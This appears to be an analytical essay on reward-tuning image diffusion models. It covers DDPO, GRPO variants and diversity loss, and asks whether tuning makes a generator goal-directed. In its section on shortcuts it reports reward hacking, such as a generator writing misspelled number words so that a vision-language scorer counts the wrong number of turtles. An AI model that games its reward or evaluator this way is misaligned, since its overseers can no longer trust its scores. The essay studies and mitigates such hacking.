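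The corresponding claim about images is an inference. Reward tuning may make the high-scoring makers more common, until one of them becomes the default when the prompt does not specify a style. The worked example with bakers fits this reading if the three kinds of picture are treated as the work of an amateur, an illustrator and a commercial photographer. The arithmetic stays the same, so the idea is compatible with the tilted distribution. It also explains why the lighting, finish and framing might all shift together, in pictures of foxes and harbours alike.

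The parallel between a chat persona and an image generator's selected style fails because only the persona can plan. A persona responds to what the user has just written, so if it has an aim, it can argue for that aim, drop an argument that fails and try another within one conversation. A style can favour soft light from the left in every picture, but a still image contains no later event that the light could help bring about. A generator that returns a polished picture when the prompt requests a child's crayon drawing has a strong preference for polish, but that preference is still not a plan.

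Reward tuning could therefore leave an image generator with a single dominant simulacrum that is not an agent. This makes the loss of variety less worrying in an image generator than in a chatbot, where the surviving character may have goals. Video generators could be somewhat more worrying than image generators, because a reward model that scores whole clips might favour certain kinds of people and behaviour as well as a certain look. The default that results from tuning could then include characters who act.

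## Whether rewarding finished images teaches a generator to pursue an outcome

An image generator might choose each denoising step based on the final picture it leads to. Pretraining does not encourage this, because it scores single steps against real images. Reward tuning might, depending on how the finished picture's score affects training on the steps that produced it.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

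Most reinforcement learning algorithms need a problem to be framed as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states, the actions, how an action leads to the next state, and the reward. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) framed denoising this way and named their method denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO).

- The *state* is the prompt c, the step number t and the partly denoised image xₜ.
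- The *action* is the slightly cleaner image xₜ₋₁.
- The *policy*, which gives each action its probability, is a bell curve around the network's prediction, with a fixed spread.
- The *next state* contains whatever image the action produced.
- The *reward* is zero at every step except the last, where a scorer rates the finished image x₀.

Here t counts down from T, for pure noise, to 0, for the finished picture. If J is the average score of the generator's pictures, DDPO estimates the change in the network's weights that raises J fastest:

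∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) · r(x₀, c) ]

E is an average over complete rollouts. Each term in the sum is the change that would make one step of a rollout more likely, multiplied by the score of the finished picture.

Suppose the network predicts 0.30 for a pixel's next value, and the sampler's random noise shifts it to 0.35. Black and colleagues subtract the prompt's average score from the finished picture's score, so the update moves the network's prediction towards 0.35 if the picture scores above average and away from 0.35 if it scores below. The update does this for every pixel in all 50 steps, whether or not that particular shift helped. Shifts that make no difference precede good and bad pictures about equally often, so their effects tend to cancel over many rollouts, while the effects of shifts that helped add up.

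Developers can also train on scored pictures without treating denoising as a sequence. In reward-weighted regression, they continue ordinary denoising training on the generator's own finished pictures, giving more weight to the high-scoring ones. Formally, this is a single decision, with the prompt as the state and the whole picture as the action. Black and colleagues tried both methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with three rewards: small image files, large image files and a high aesthetic score. DDPO did better on all three. They explain that regression relies on an approximate probability for the whole picture, while DDPO can calculate the probability of each step exactly. Describing denoising as 50 decisions is therefore a good way to compute an update, but doesn't by itself show that the generator decides anything.

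### Adding randomness to flow models

DDPO learns from random shifts, and the usual sampler for a flow model has none after the initial noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by changing the sampler during tuning. In the notation of the earlier flow formula, where t runs from 0 for noise to 1 for the image, a step of length h becomes

x_next = x + h·v − [h·σ² / (2(1 − t))]·ε̂ + σ·√h·z

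where v is the direction from the network, ε̂ is the noise it implies is in the canvas, z is fresh noise and σ sets the amount of randomness. The third term removes some extra noise and the last term puts fresh noise in. For small steps the two balance, so the canvases at each stage have the same distribution as before. Too little randomness slowed learning in their tests, while too much ruined the pictures and left nothing to reward. (*Neighbor GRPO* (2025) describes a way to tune flow models without this conversion.)

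The "GRPO" in the name is an algorithm from language models, group relative policy optimization. The generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt, and each picture receives an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Four rollouts with scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6 get advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training then makes every step of the last rollout more likely and every step of the first less likely. *AdaGRPO* (2026) uses the same rule, with one advantage for all the steps of a rollout.

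Many older algorithms also train a value network, which predicts the final score from an unfinished state. GRPO doesn't use one, so no part of the training program estimates how an unfinished image of a fox will turn out. If the tuned generator makes such estimates, it must have learned to do so on its own.

Liu and colleagues generated training pictures in 10 steps instead of the model's usual 40, and found that this did not lower the final reward. The network therefore did not learn a fixed sequence of ten steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score rose from 63% to 95% on GenEval, which uses object detectors to check whether a picture has the right objects, colours and positions. Its accuracy at rendering text rose from 59% to 92%.

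### Learning without random trials

Reward backpropagation uses the reward model more directly. Most reward models are neural networks, so a training program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score, then trace that effect back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. The generator still has to complete a rollout, but the method doesn't need to try random shifts to see which ones precede a high score. Each step receives its own signal, according to how much it affected the result. The reward has to be differentiable, meaning that small changes in the picture must produce calculable changes in the score, which rules out a plain count of detected objects. Liu and colleagues list reward backpropagation and policy-gradient training, which they use, as separate families of methods.

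Preference optimisation trains on pairs of images made for the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In the usual version for diffusion models, the training program adds noise to both images and compares the tuned network's denoising errors with those of a frozen copy. It then adjusts the tuned network to do relatively better on the preferred image and relatively worse on the rejected one. With a fixed collection of pairs, the program never runs the generator from noise to picture. Some versions collect new pairs from the model as it trains, which does require running it from noise to picture.

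| Method | Does training sample rollouts? | What each denoising step learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No | Error against a real image |
| Reward-weighted regression | Yes | Error against the model's own pictures, weighted by score |
| DDPO and Flow-GRPO | Yes | The final score, shared by every step |
| Reward backpropagation | Yes | The effect of that step on the final score |
| Preference optimisation on fixed pairs | No | Relative error on preferred and rejected images |

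Preference optimisation is a problem for the view that rollouts turn a generator into an agent. Its loss is derived from the same KL-penalised objective used in reinforcement learning, so in theory both methods have the same optimum, a tilted distribution. If only one of the two generators were an agent, we couldn't tell which from their images at that optimum. Real runs do differ, and Liu and colleagues report much higher scores for Flow-GRPO than for preference optimisation, but a better sharpened sampler would also score higher.

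### The condition that this training meets

DDPO and Flow-GRPO score the model's own finished pictures, which pretraining never does. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and an object detector counts four in the finished picture, training makes an early step that left room for the fourth more likely. Formally, this meets the condition under which janus expected agents to appear.

Research papers already use the word "agent". *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024), for example, describes an agent that takes denoising actions to maximise its expected reward. But in a Markov decision process, "agent" is the standard name for whatever has the policy. An untuned base model also has a policy in this sense, since it assigns probabilities to the next canvas. The label therefore isn't evidence about what tuning did.

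The environment is also unusually limited. The next state is the image that the last action produced, so nothing can interfere between the two. In robotics, however, a robot's movements have effects that the denoising process does not determine. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) trains robots that choose movements by denoising, so it needs an inner layer of decisions for the denoising steps and an outer one for the robot's surroundings. An image generator has only the inner layer, because the sampler is its whole environment. No state outside the canvas can help it, so it has no resources to gather, and it can't obtain more time because the number of steps is normally fixed.

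*PAST* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception to the fixed length, because it ends a training rollout early once separate checks indicate that the canvas is clean and matches the prompt. The method also rewards the generator for moving away from the initial noise quickly. The generator could in principle shorten a rollout, but only by making a canvas that passes the checks sooner.

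These limits narrow what a generator could learn to pursue, but they are weaker evidence that it pursues nothing. An image's early layout constrains every later step, so a generator could set the layout as a means to a particular finished image.

A more serious problem for the agent reading comes from the mathematics of the tilted distribution. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal tuned generator multiplies the base model's probability of each next canvas by

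V(canvas) = the average of exp(r/β) over the pictures that the base model would go on to make from it

and then renormalises. (*PAST* proves a version of this rule for its own mixture of rewards.) Suppose that two next canvases, A and B, are equally likely under the base model. It would turn A into a glossy portrait half the time and B one time in ten. If a glossy portrait scores 1, anything else scores 0 and β is 0.2, then V is about 74.7 for A and 15.7 for B. The tuned generator would choose A about 83% of the time.

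So even a perfect sharpened sampler favours steps for what they tend to lead to. It doesn't need to calculate V during a run, because training can store the result in the weights as a tendency to turn canvases like this one towards A. A pretrained generator's steps already depend on possible finished pictures in a similar way, since its direction is an average over the pictures compatible with the canvas. Reward tuning adds a preference among those pictures. This behaviour alone satisfies the first half of the definition of an agent, which leaves the second half, finding another way when one is blocked, to separate the two views.

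### Turner's argument about reward

*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, argues that reward strengthens the computations in a network that came before it. If a system is rewarded for picking up trash, for example, the reward strengthens computations such as those for recognising trash and putting it away. In Turner's phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He concludes that reward does not measure how good an outcome is, as many people would assume, and that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value the reward signal itself as their main goal.

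DDPO's formula fits this description closely. The score appears only as a number that multiplies an update. The network's inputs are the prompt, the step number and the canvas, so it never receives the score, even in training. In ordinary use there may be no scorer. If pictures with soft light score well, the update strengthens whatever computation produced soft light, and the network needn't represent that soft light was rewarded.

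*when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about Turner's essay, reports that the writer gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For image generators, distinguishing the training algorithm from the trained network resolves part of this dispute. The training algorithm, DDPO, is designed to achieve a high average score, but the finished network would need some internal estimate of the score to pursue it.

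*DiT-Reward* builds a reward model from a pretrained image generator, so a generator's activations can contain much of the information needed to judge a picture. A tuned generator could therefore estimate how well its image will score. No one has shown that it uses that information to steer towards a high score.

Turner's argument is also compatible with the agent view because, even if his assumptions about training hold, it rules out only reward as the goal. His trash-collecting system doesn't pursue reward, but it may well seek trash. Likewise, a tuned generator might pursue some quality of the picture, such as soft light, without representing the score.

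### The turtles and other shortcuts

One case of reward hacking in DDPO comes from a counting task, in which each prompt specified a number of animals. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each generated image, and the reward was the similarity in meaning between its description and the prompt. The generator began to add text resembling the requested number to the image instead of drawing the right number of animals. In the example that Black and colleagues print, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles.

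Ordinary selection can produce this behaviour, even though it may look like cunning. Suppose a few early pictures contain marks that look vaguely like "six". LLaVA is known to be easily misled by writing, so it describes these pictures as showing six turtles, and they outscore the others. The update makes such marks slightly more common, and in the next round the more legible ones score higher. The generator never needs to represent LLaVA, the score or the idea of deceiving anyone. This explanation requires the base model to produce letter-like marks sometimes. Black and colleagues don't report how often it did, but pictures with writing in them are common in training data of this kind.

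The misspelling is compatible with selection that stopped once the images scored well enough, but it is weak evidence because Stable Diffusion v1.4 spelled badly regardless of the task.

Drawing exactly six turtles is hard, and the training run arrived at an easier alternative, writing "six", by making many pictures and keeping what scored well. This resembles finding another means when one is blocked, but each picture came from a network that already had a somewhat stronger or weaker tendency to include writing. If anything here fits the definition of an agent, it is the whole training loop, with its scorer and repeated updates. Developers release only the generator, which can't search in this way after training.

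A reward for large image files led to a simpler result. The pictures gradually lost all recognisable content and turned into fine-grained noise, which is hard to compress. This doesn't require a goal either, because adding a little more fine detail nearly always raises the score a little. The files really did get larger, so the generator wasn't exploiting a faulty scorer. The fault was that the reward didn't also require the picture to show something.

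Some changes had no direct connection to the reward. When Black and colleagues tuned the model on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", using LLaVA's descriptions to score the pictures, nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons. The researchers suggest that the pretraining data may contain more drawings than photographs of animals doing human activities, or that LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily. If the pretraining data explains the change, the style came with the subject matter. If LLaVA's recognition explains it, the style was a means to a higher score, but selection could favour it without the generator representing it as a means.

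The dolphin prompt also shows that tuning can do more than promote pictures that the base model already made for that prompt. Black and colleagues report that the base model never succeeded at this prompt, so training on it alone would have had nothing to reward. The model improved because it learned from other prompts. This is evidence that it learned a transferable skill, which an agent would need but a network without goals can also acquire.

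### What GARDO changed

Liu and colleagues showed that a high score doesn't require degraded pictures. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for GenEval with and without a KL penalty, and both versions reached 95%. On unrelated prompts, DeQA, a measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it. Because the degraded version scored no higher on GenEval, the degradation looks more like drift in qualities that the object detector didn't measure than like a successful strategy for raising the score.

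The penalty made training slower, and some prompts still produced hacks. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the protection without slowing training. Their method, Gated and Adaptive Regularization with Diversity-aware Optimization, makes three changes.

The gate applies the KL penalty only to suspicious pictures, about 10% of each batch. To find them, it compares the scorer used in training with two others, an aesthetic predictor and a preference model called ImageReward. A picture's suspicion value is the share of the batch it outscores on the training scorer minus the average share it outscores on the other two. For example, if the training scorer measures text accuracy, a picture that outscores 95% of the batch on that measure but only 20% and 30% on the others has a suspicion value of 0.70.

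The adaptive part periodically replaces the frozen reference model with a recent copy of the model being tuned, so the penalty doesn't pull the generator back towards an earlier level of ability. The last change gives extra weight to pictures that score above their group's average and also differ from the rest of the group.

The table shows results for two tasks, rendering text and composing objects. Neither training nor the gate used HPSv3, a model of human preference, so a drop in the HPSv3 score is a reasonable warning of reward hacking.

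| Model | Text accuracy | HPSv3 after text tuning | GenEval | HPSv3 after GenEval tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| GRPO with a constant penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

He and colleagues ran every version for the same number of updates within each task. On each task, GARDO equalled or nearly matched the unpenalised score while avoiding most of the damage, though HPSv3 was still below its starting value after GenEval tuning. When they continued the text run from 600 to 1,400 updates, text accuracy rose to 0.96 and HPSv3 slipped to 9.51. Their results on the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward are less informative, because the gate had used both to choose which pictures to penalise.

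They also found a problem in GRPO's arithmetic, which divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.899, 0.900 and 0.901 therefore produce the same advantages as scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, namely about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the pictures are almost equally good, tiny scoring errors then drive the update at full strength. Removing the division reduced the damage. Without a KL penalty, HPSv3 after text tuning was 8.32 instead of 8.11. The generator is unlikely to be pursuing an error of 0.001, but repeated updates can still amplify it.

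In a separate counting test, He and colleagues trained on pictures of one to nine objects and tested on ten and 11. The base model got ten objects right 1% of the time, unpenalised GRPO 28% and GARDO 38%. For 11 objects, the figures were 1%, 15% and 18%. They call this emerging behaviour, meaning that the base model lacked it. Liu and colleagues similarly found that training on two to four objects raised accuracy on five or six from 13% to 48%.

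Such results count against the narrowest version of the reweighting view, in which tuning changes each prompt's pictures separately. We would also expect them if the generator had learned a general rule for matching a number. That rule could be part of a goal, and failure on every new number would have weakened the agent view. But a calculator also applies its rules to new numbers, without pursuing a goal. The test changed the request but didn't block the generator's usual way of fulfilling it, so it can't distinguish a general skill from the pursuit of a correct count.

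### One reward for every step

*Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) argues that reward hacking comes from copying one final score to every denoising step, which encourages shortcuts such as repetitive structures and over-amplified local patterns. In its account, a single score suits the steps badly because they have different roles. Early in a run, the image is mostly noise and has little connection to the final score. In the middle, the picture takes shape and the score becomes informative. Near the end, further pressure from the reward can only exaggerate small details.

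Stage-Guided Per-step Optimization divides each rollout into early, middle and late stages by tracking how fast the noise falls and how fast the picture's match to the prompt changes. It rewards early steps for moving away from the initial noise, gives middle steps the usual final score plus a bonus for useful changes, and penalizes late steps for departing from the picture the pretrained model would have made.

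They compared methods on Stable Diffusion v1.5 by training each one until its aesthetic score was close to 6. They then measured Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is better when lower. It was 95.15 for DDPO and 49.36 for the new method. Prompt match was 0.243 before tuning, 0.239 with DDPO and 0.244 with the new method. Pictures with about the same score can therefore differ from good pictures by very different amounts, as in the GenEval experiment of Liu and colleagues.

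The copied-reward explanation is less convincing than the results. DDPO's formula gives every step the same final score, but summing over the steps still gives the correct gradient of the average score. If all rollouts have the same number of steps, adding up the copies only rescales the total, so copying can't make a shortcut more rewarding than the scorer already makes it.

Giving every step the same credit can make learning noisier. Useless changes cancel out only over many rollouts, and a real run has a limited number, so training will strengthen some features that merely happened to be present in high-scoring pictures. This would be a particularly clear example of Turner's mechanism, since training would strengthen computations that preceded the reward without contributing to it. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) addresses this problem by giving each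 step separate credit.

The experiments don't isolate that cause, because Yan and colleagues changed the rewards as well as their timing. The late-stage reward acts much like a KL penalty, which is known to limit reward hacking. In their comparison of the components, adding it to the other two raised prompt match from 0.241 to 0.244. No variant keeps DDPO's reward and changes only how it is divided among the steps. If such a variant removed the shortcuts, noisy credit assignment probably caused them, but if they remained, they probably raised the score. In either case, the generator wouldn't have to represent the score.

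## What the loss of variety in reward-tuned image generators shows

Reward-tuned generators usually produce a narrower range of pictures than their base models. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) calls this "preference mode collapse", because repeated optimisation draws the output towards the few kinds of picture that the reward model scores highest. Several research groups have measured the loss of variety, but their results are evidence that a generator is an agent only if a system without goals would be unlikely to show the same loss.

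### Measuring variety

The most common measure is pairwise distance. Researchers generate n pictures for one prompt from different starting noise and convert each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together. They then average the distance d over all pairs:

D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] · Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over the pairs with i < j

The embeddings often come from DreamSim, a network trained to match people's judgments of visual similarity.

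An average can mislead, though. Suppose a set of twenty pictures contains ten copies of one fox picture and ten of another, with a distance of 1 between the two. D is about 0.53. A second set contains twenty different fox pictures, each at a distance of 0.5 from all the others, so D is 0.50. By this measure the first set is slightly more varied, although it contains only two distinct pictures.

The Vendi score corrects this by estimating the effective number of different pictures. It starts from a table of the similarities between all pairs, divided by n. If the eigenvalues of that table are λᵢ, the score is

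V = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

A set of identical pictures scores 1, and a set of n completely different pictures scores n. If similarity is 1 minus distance, the set with two foxes scores 2 and the set with twenty foxes scores about 8.1.

Coverage, or recall, compares the generated pictures with a reference set. Researchers draw a sphere around each generated picture in the embedding space, extending, for example, to its tenth-nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of reference pictures that fall inside at least one sphere. The reference set can be real images, in which case recall shows how much of the real distribution the generator covers. Studies of reward tuning often use the base model's pictures instead, so the base model scores 1 by construction and the tuned model's score shows how much of the base model's range survives.

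Recall also falls when a generator's pictures change in kind without becoming more alike. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a measure that compares only the spread of two sets of pictures. All these measures can miss repetition within a picture, such as a crowd in which everyone has the same face. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes DisCo, a method that penalises this repetition by comparing every pair of faces.

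### How much variety tuning removes

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, then generated 40 pictures for each of 40 prompts. They compared GRPO, with and without a KL penalty, with methods designed to preserve variety, including their own, DRIFT, and an earlier one from *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The table gives results for tuning with PickScore, a model of human preference, with rewards rescaled to 0–1.

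| Generator and tuning | Pairwise distance | Vendi score | Recall of base model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, untuned | 0.748 | 79.0 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| GRPO | 0.380 | 36.9 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.415 | 43.7 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.450 | 41.4 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| DRIFT | 0.570 | 44.9 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, untuned | 0.647 | 72.7 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| GRPO | 0.376 | 36.2 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
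| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.401 | 39.1 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.440 | 42.6 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| DRIFT | 0.469 | 44.0 | 0.17 | 0.91 |

GRPO cut the pairwise distance by 49% on the older generator and 42% on the newer one. The KL penalty prevented only about a tenth of the loss in each case, though a stronger penalty would have prevented more.

The Vendi scores before tuning are above 40, the number of pictures per prompt, so each score must cover pictures for several prompts. The scores could therefore have fallen because pictures for the same prompt became more alike, because pictures for different prompts did, or both.

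DRIFT generates twice as many pictures as it needs and trains on a group of them that lie close together, which removes outliers. It also adds noise to the encoded prompt and gives a bonus to pictures that differ from the rest of their group. It ended with a higher reward and more variety than GRPO, so GRPO had lost more variety than was necessary to reach its reward. But DRIFT's bonus uses DreamSim, which the table also uses to measure pairwise distances. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRIFT's average advantage over the other tuned generators was 36% on that measure and only 9% on the Vendi score, so some of the improvement in variety may be specific to DreamSim.

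DiverseGRPO sorts the pictures generated for a prompt into clusters by visual similarity. Each picture gets a bonus proportional to √(N/n), where N is the total number of pictures and n is the number in its cluster. If fifteen of sixteen pictures show an elephant from the front and one shows it from the side, each front view gets a bonus of about 1.03 before weighting, and the side view gets 4. Liu, Huang and colleagues report that a rare side view of an elephant appeared at step 720 of a tuning run, and that the bonus helped the model keep producing such views later in training.

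They compared their method with Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, also using PickScore. Pairwise distance was 0.152 instead of 0.128 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and 0.158 instead of 0.138 on FLUX.1-dev, with slightly higher rewards in both cases. (These distances are on a different scale from those in the table, so only comparisons within each study are meaningful.)

They also tested which part of a rollout most affects variety by having several rollouts share their early denoising steps and then separate. The later the rollouts separated, the more alike the finished pictures were. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change. The usual KL penalty is weakest in those steps because it divides the squared difference between the tuned and base models' next canvases by the variance of the sampler's noise. Doubling the noise cuts the penalty for the same difference to a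 quarter. DiverseGRPO removes that division for the first few steps and drops the penalty afterwards.

Jena and colleagues traced the trade-off between reward and variety by tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL through reward backpropagation, with KL penalties of eight strengths from 0.1 to 50. In general, keeping more of the base model's variety meant getting less reward. The best strength depended on the generator. When tuned for PickScore at a strength of 10, SDXL produced good pictures but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down.

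They found a better compromise by combining the base and tuned networks during generation:

direction = γ · (base direction) + (1 − γ) · (tuned direction)

The weight γ falls from 1 at the start of a rollout to 0 at the end, so the base network sets the layout and the tuned network finishes the picture. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred the results to those of the tuned network alone for both variety and quality.

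The training method also provides an unplanned test of the agent view, because it traced the score back through only the last of 25 denoising steps. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic", the tuned SDXL still lost its variety of poses and backgrounds, which form in much earlier steps. All the steps share the same weights, so a change learned at the last step can spread to the others. Training never measured how an early step affected the score, so this loss of variety can't have come from rewarding early steps for their consequences.

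The loss of variety also depends on the algorithm. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compares PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with LOOP, which learns from several pictures per prompt. Both tuned a generator for aesthetic score. PPO produced the least variety on all four animal prompts. LOOP with four pictures per prompt earned the highest reward and kept much more variety, so the reward alone doesn't show how much variety a generator has lost.

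### Explanations from the learning rule

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes a feedback loop in ordinary reward maximisation. The average score is Σ p(o)·r(o), so each outcome's reward is weighted by how often the model already produces it. The paper analyses an idealised model with one adjustable number per outcome and a formula called softmax that turns these numbers into probabilities. Under exact training, the ratio between outcomes i and j changes according to

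d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a is an outcome's reward minus the current average. Suppose that 30% of a generator's foxes are photographs and 10% are woodcuts, all scoring 1, while the other 60% are failures that score 0. The average is 0.4, so photographs and woodcuts both have an advantage of 0.6. The products are 0.18 and 0.06, so photographs gain on woodcuts although they are no better. If training continued for ever, this equation would eventually eliminate the woodcuts, ever more slowly as the failures disappeared.

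The paper claims that collapse also happens when rewards are equal. According to its own equation, this is true only while some outcome with a lower reward remains. If all outcomes have the same reward, every advantage is zero and training changes nothing.

Liu, Huang and colleagues use the same idealisation as the earlier argument about early stopping, in which the ratio between two kinds of picture changes only if their rewards differ. Photographs and woodcuts then stay at three to one throughout, as they do in the tilted distribution that GX-Chen and colleagues analysed. The two idealisations give different results because they make different assumptions about how training changes probabilities. A real generator's pictures all depend on shared weights, so it satisfies neither set of assumptions exactly. Both idealisations predict collapse when one kind of picture scores higher than the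 rest.

The expected-return paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group, which should make outcomes occur in proportion to their rewards. In a two-dimensional test grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one, even with a bonus for randomness. The corrected version found all four and reduced the distance from the ideal distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. The paper's other experiments were on language models and molecules. The correction can't be applied directly to images, because a generator almost never makes exactly the same picture twice. DiverseGRPO's bonus for small clusters is a milder version of the same idea.

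Alex Turner (screen name TurnTrout) had earlier suggested that the fault lies in how some algorithms compute each update. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) give the example of a model that gets a reward of 1 for completing "We had a" with "wedding" and 0.5 for completing it with "party". Training compares each reward with a running estimate of the expected reward. After "party" the estimate drops, so the next "wedding" is again better than expected and is reinforced again. In their four-episode example, the probability of "wedding" rises from 50% to 73%, 82%, 82% and 88%. It keeps rising towards 100%, although the difference in reward stays the same.

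They propose comparing each reward with the estimate for the same word instead. Once the model expects a reward of 1 for "wedding", producing the word again changes nothing, and its probability settles at about 62%. In a small test on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, PPO learned a single strategy, while the modified algorithm kept a mixture. But the modified algorithm's results varied between runs and seemed to drift towards uniformly random play, which is a poor way to preserve variety. A commenter on the post blamed the swings in the example on its fixed learning rate. Another pointed out that total collapse is sometimes desirable, as in a choice between saving a life and committing murder.

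GRPO compares pictures within a group and keeps no running estimate, so this swing can't occur in it. But training can still keep reinforcing a fixed difference in reward without limit, which is Turner's more general point. GRPO makes this more likely because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which amplifies even tiny differences. GARDO removes that division. A later footnote says Turner became less confident that RLHF was the main cause of collapse in language models. Both accounts explain how collapse can happen in a network that has no representation of the reward.

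### Losing variety without training on outcomes

The strongest comparison comes from a generator whose weights never changed. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Zhai, Kasa and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways to generate four pictures together with FLUX.1-dev. In one, FK steering, the sampler periodically estimates what each unfinished picture will become, scores the estimates with a reward model, and tends to replace low-scoring candidates with copies of high-scoring ones.

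Ordinary sampling gave an average pairwise distance of 0.663. FK steering reduced it to 0.306, and another reward-steering method, DAS, reduced it to 0.059. The average reward rose only from 9.65 to 10.07 with FK steering and 10.26 with DAS. NegToMe, which pushes the candidates apart and ignores reward, raised the distance to 0.885 but lowered the reward to 8.17. The same weights therefore produced both near-duplicates and unusually varied pictures. The steering methods use a reward, but the sampler applies it, so the network can't have acquired a preference from it. The comparison with tuning is imperfect because the copying done during steering makes the four pictures alike, and separate runs would probably differ more.

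Guidance can also narrow the range, without using any reward model. At each step, most samplers compute one direction with the prompt, v_c, and one without it, v₀, and then exaggerate the difference:

v = v₀ + w · (v_c − v₀)

A guidance strength w of 1 has no extra effect. Higher values favour pictures that clearly fit the prompt, roughly by multiplying each picture's probability by its fit to the power w − 1. If a plain photograph of a fox fits the word "fox" three times as well as an abstract painting of one, a strength of 5 multiplies the photograph's probability relative to the painting's by about 81. *DiffExp* (2025) reports that adjusting guidance during generation makes samples more varied, and uses this to improve exploration during reward tuning.

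A related method, CADS, weakens the prompt's influence by adding noise to its encoding. Liu, Li and colleagues found that it raised the pairwise distance of untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.748 to 0.781, while the reward fell from 0.27 to 0.23. Recall fell to 0.66 although the pictures were more varied, so a low recall alone doesn't establish a collapse. Guidance also affects the baselines in these studies. Jena and colleagues used a guidance strength of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so their base-model pictures had probably already lost some variety.

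The evidence on distillation is less direct. Liu, Huang and colleagues cite a comparison by Astolfi and others in which LDM-Turbo, a newer model built to generate images in few steps, was more realistic and more faithful to prompts than the older LDM but less varied. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because models of different generations can differ in other ways.

The best measurements of fine-tuning on curated material still come from text, where Springer and colleagues found that training on a narrow set of examples reduced variety. Text-davinci-002 is a similar case. Among image generators, untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium already had a lower pairwise distance than untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.647 against 0.748). More selective training data could explain the difference, but so could changes in the network or the captions. Curated images are therefore a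 plausible but not an established cause.

### From lost variety to a goal

A loss of variety does not show that a network has a preference. FLUX.1-dev lost nearly all its variety under reward steering while its weights were frozen, and training can also favour one of several equally good kinds of picture just because it was already common. The kinds of picture that remain are more informative. The higher rewards in the table show that tuning favoured pictures that PickScore rates highly, which is a preference only in the thin sense that a loaded die favours sixes.

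A shared look across unrelated prompts is also weak evidence that a generator has a single goal. *Generative AI mode collapse* gives "the Midjourney look" as an example, and a single reward model that favours one style could produce it. Suppose that soft light appears in 20% of a generator's fox pictures and 5% of its harbour pictures, and that tuning multiplies the odds of soft light by 50. It then appears in about 93% of the fox pictures and 72% of the harbour pictures. The two prompts now share a look because the same reward model scored both, even if the generator has no goal that connects them. Shared weights can also carry a style from one prompt to another, as with the cartoon-like animals that Black and colleagues found. An agent that pursued soft light would produce the same pictures, so the shared look does little to show which explanation is right.

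A generator that stays varied under a diversity bonus could still have a goal, because the bonus changes what training rewards and an agent trained to earn it would also produce varied pictures. Liu, Li and colleagues claim to prove that their bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. The mathematical result they rely on requires the added term to have the same value at the end of every rollout, but their bonus depends on how much the finished picture differs from its group. If two pictures score 1.0 and 0.9 and earn bonuses of 0 and 0.2, the second becomes the better choice. DRIFT and DiverseGRPO apply their bonuses during tuning, so they show that training can prevent some of the loss of variety, not that a collapsed generator can recover it.

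### What each view predicts

The predictions in this table are inferences from the three views, whose defenders have mostly not stated them for images.

| View | Extent of collapse | Location | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning makes an agent | Large after training on outcomes, small otherwise | Mainly early steps, chosen for the picture they lead to | Low, with a return to the preferred picture after a disturbance |
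| Tuning reweights pictures | Set by differences in reward and the strength of the penalty | In features that affect the score | High if the reward's influence weakens |
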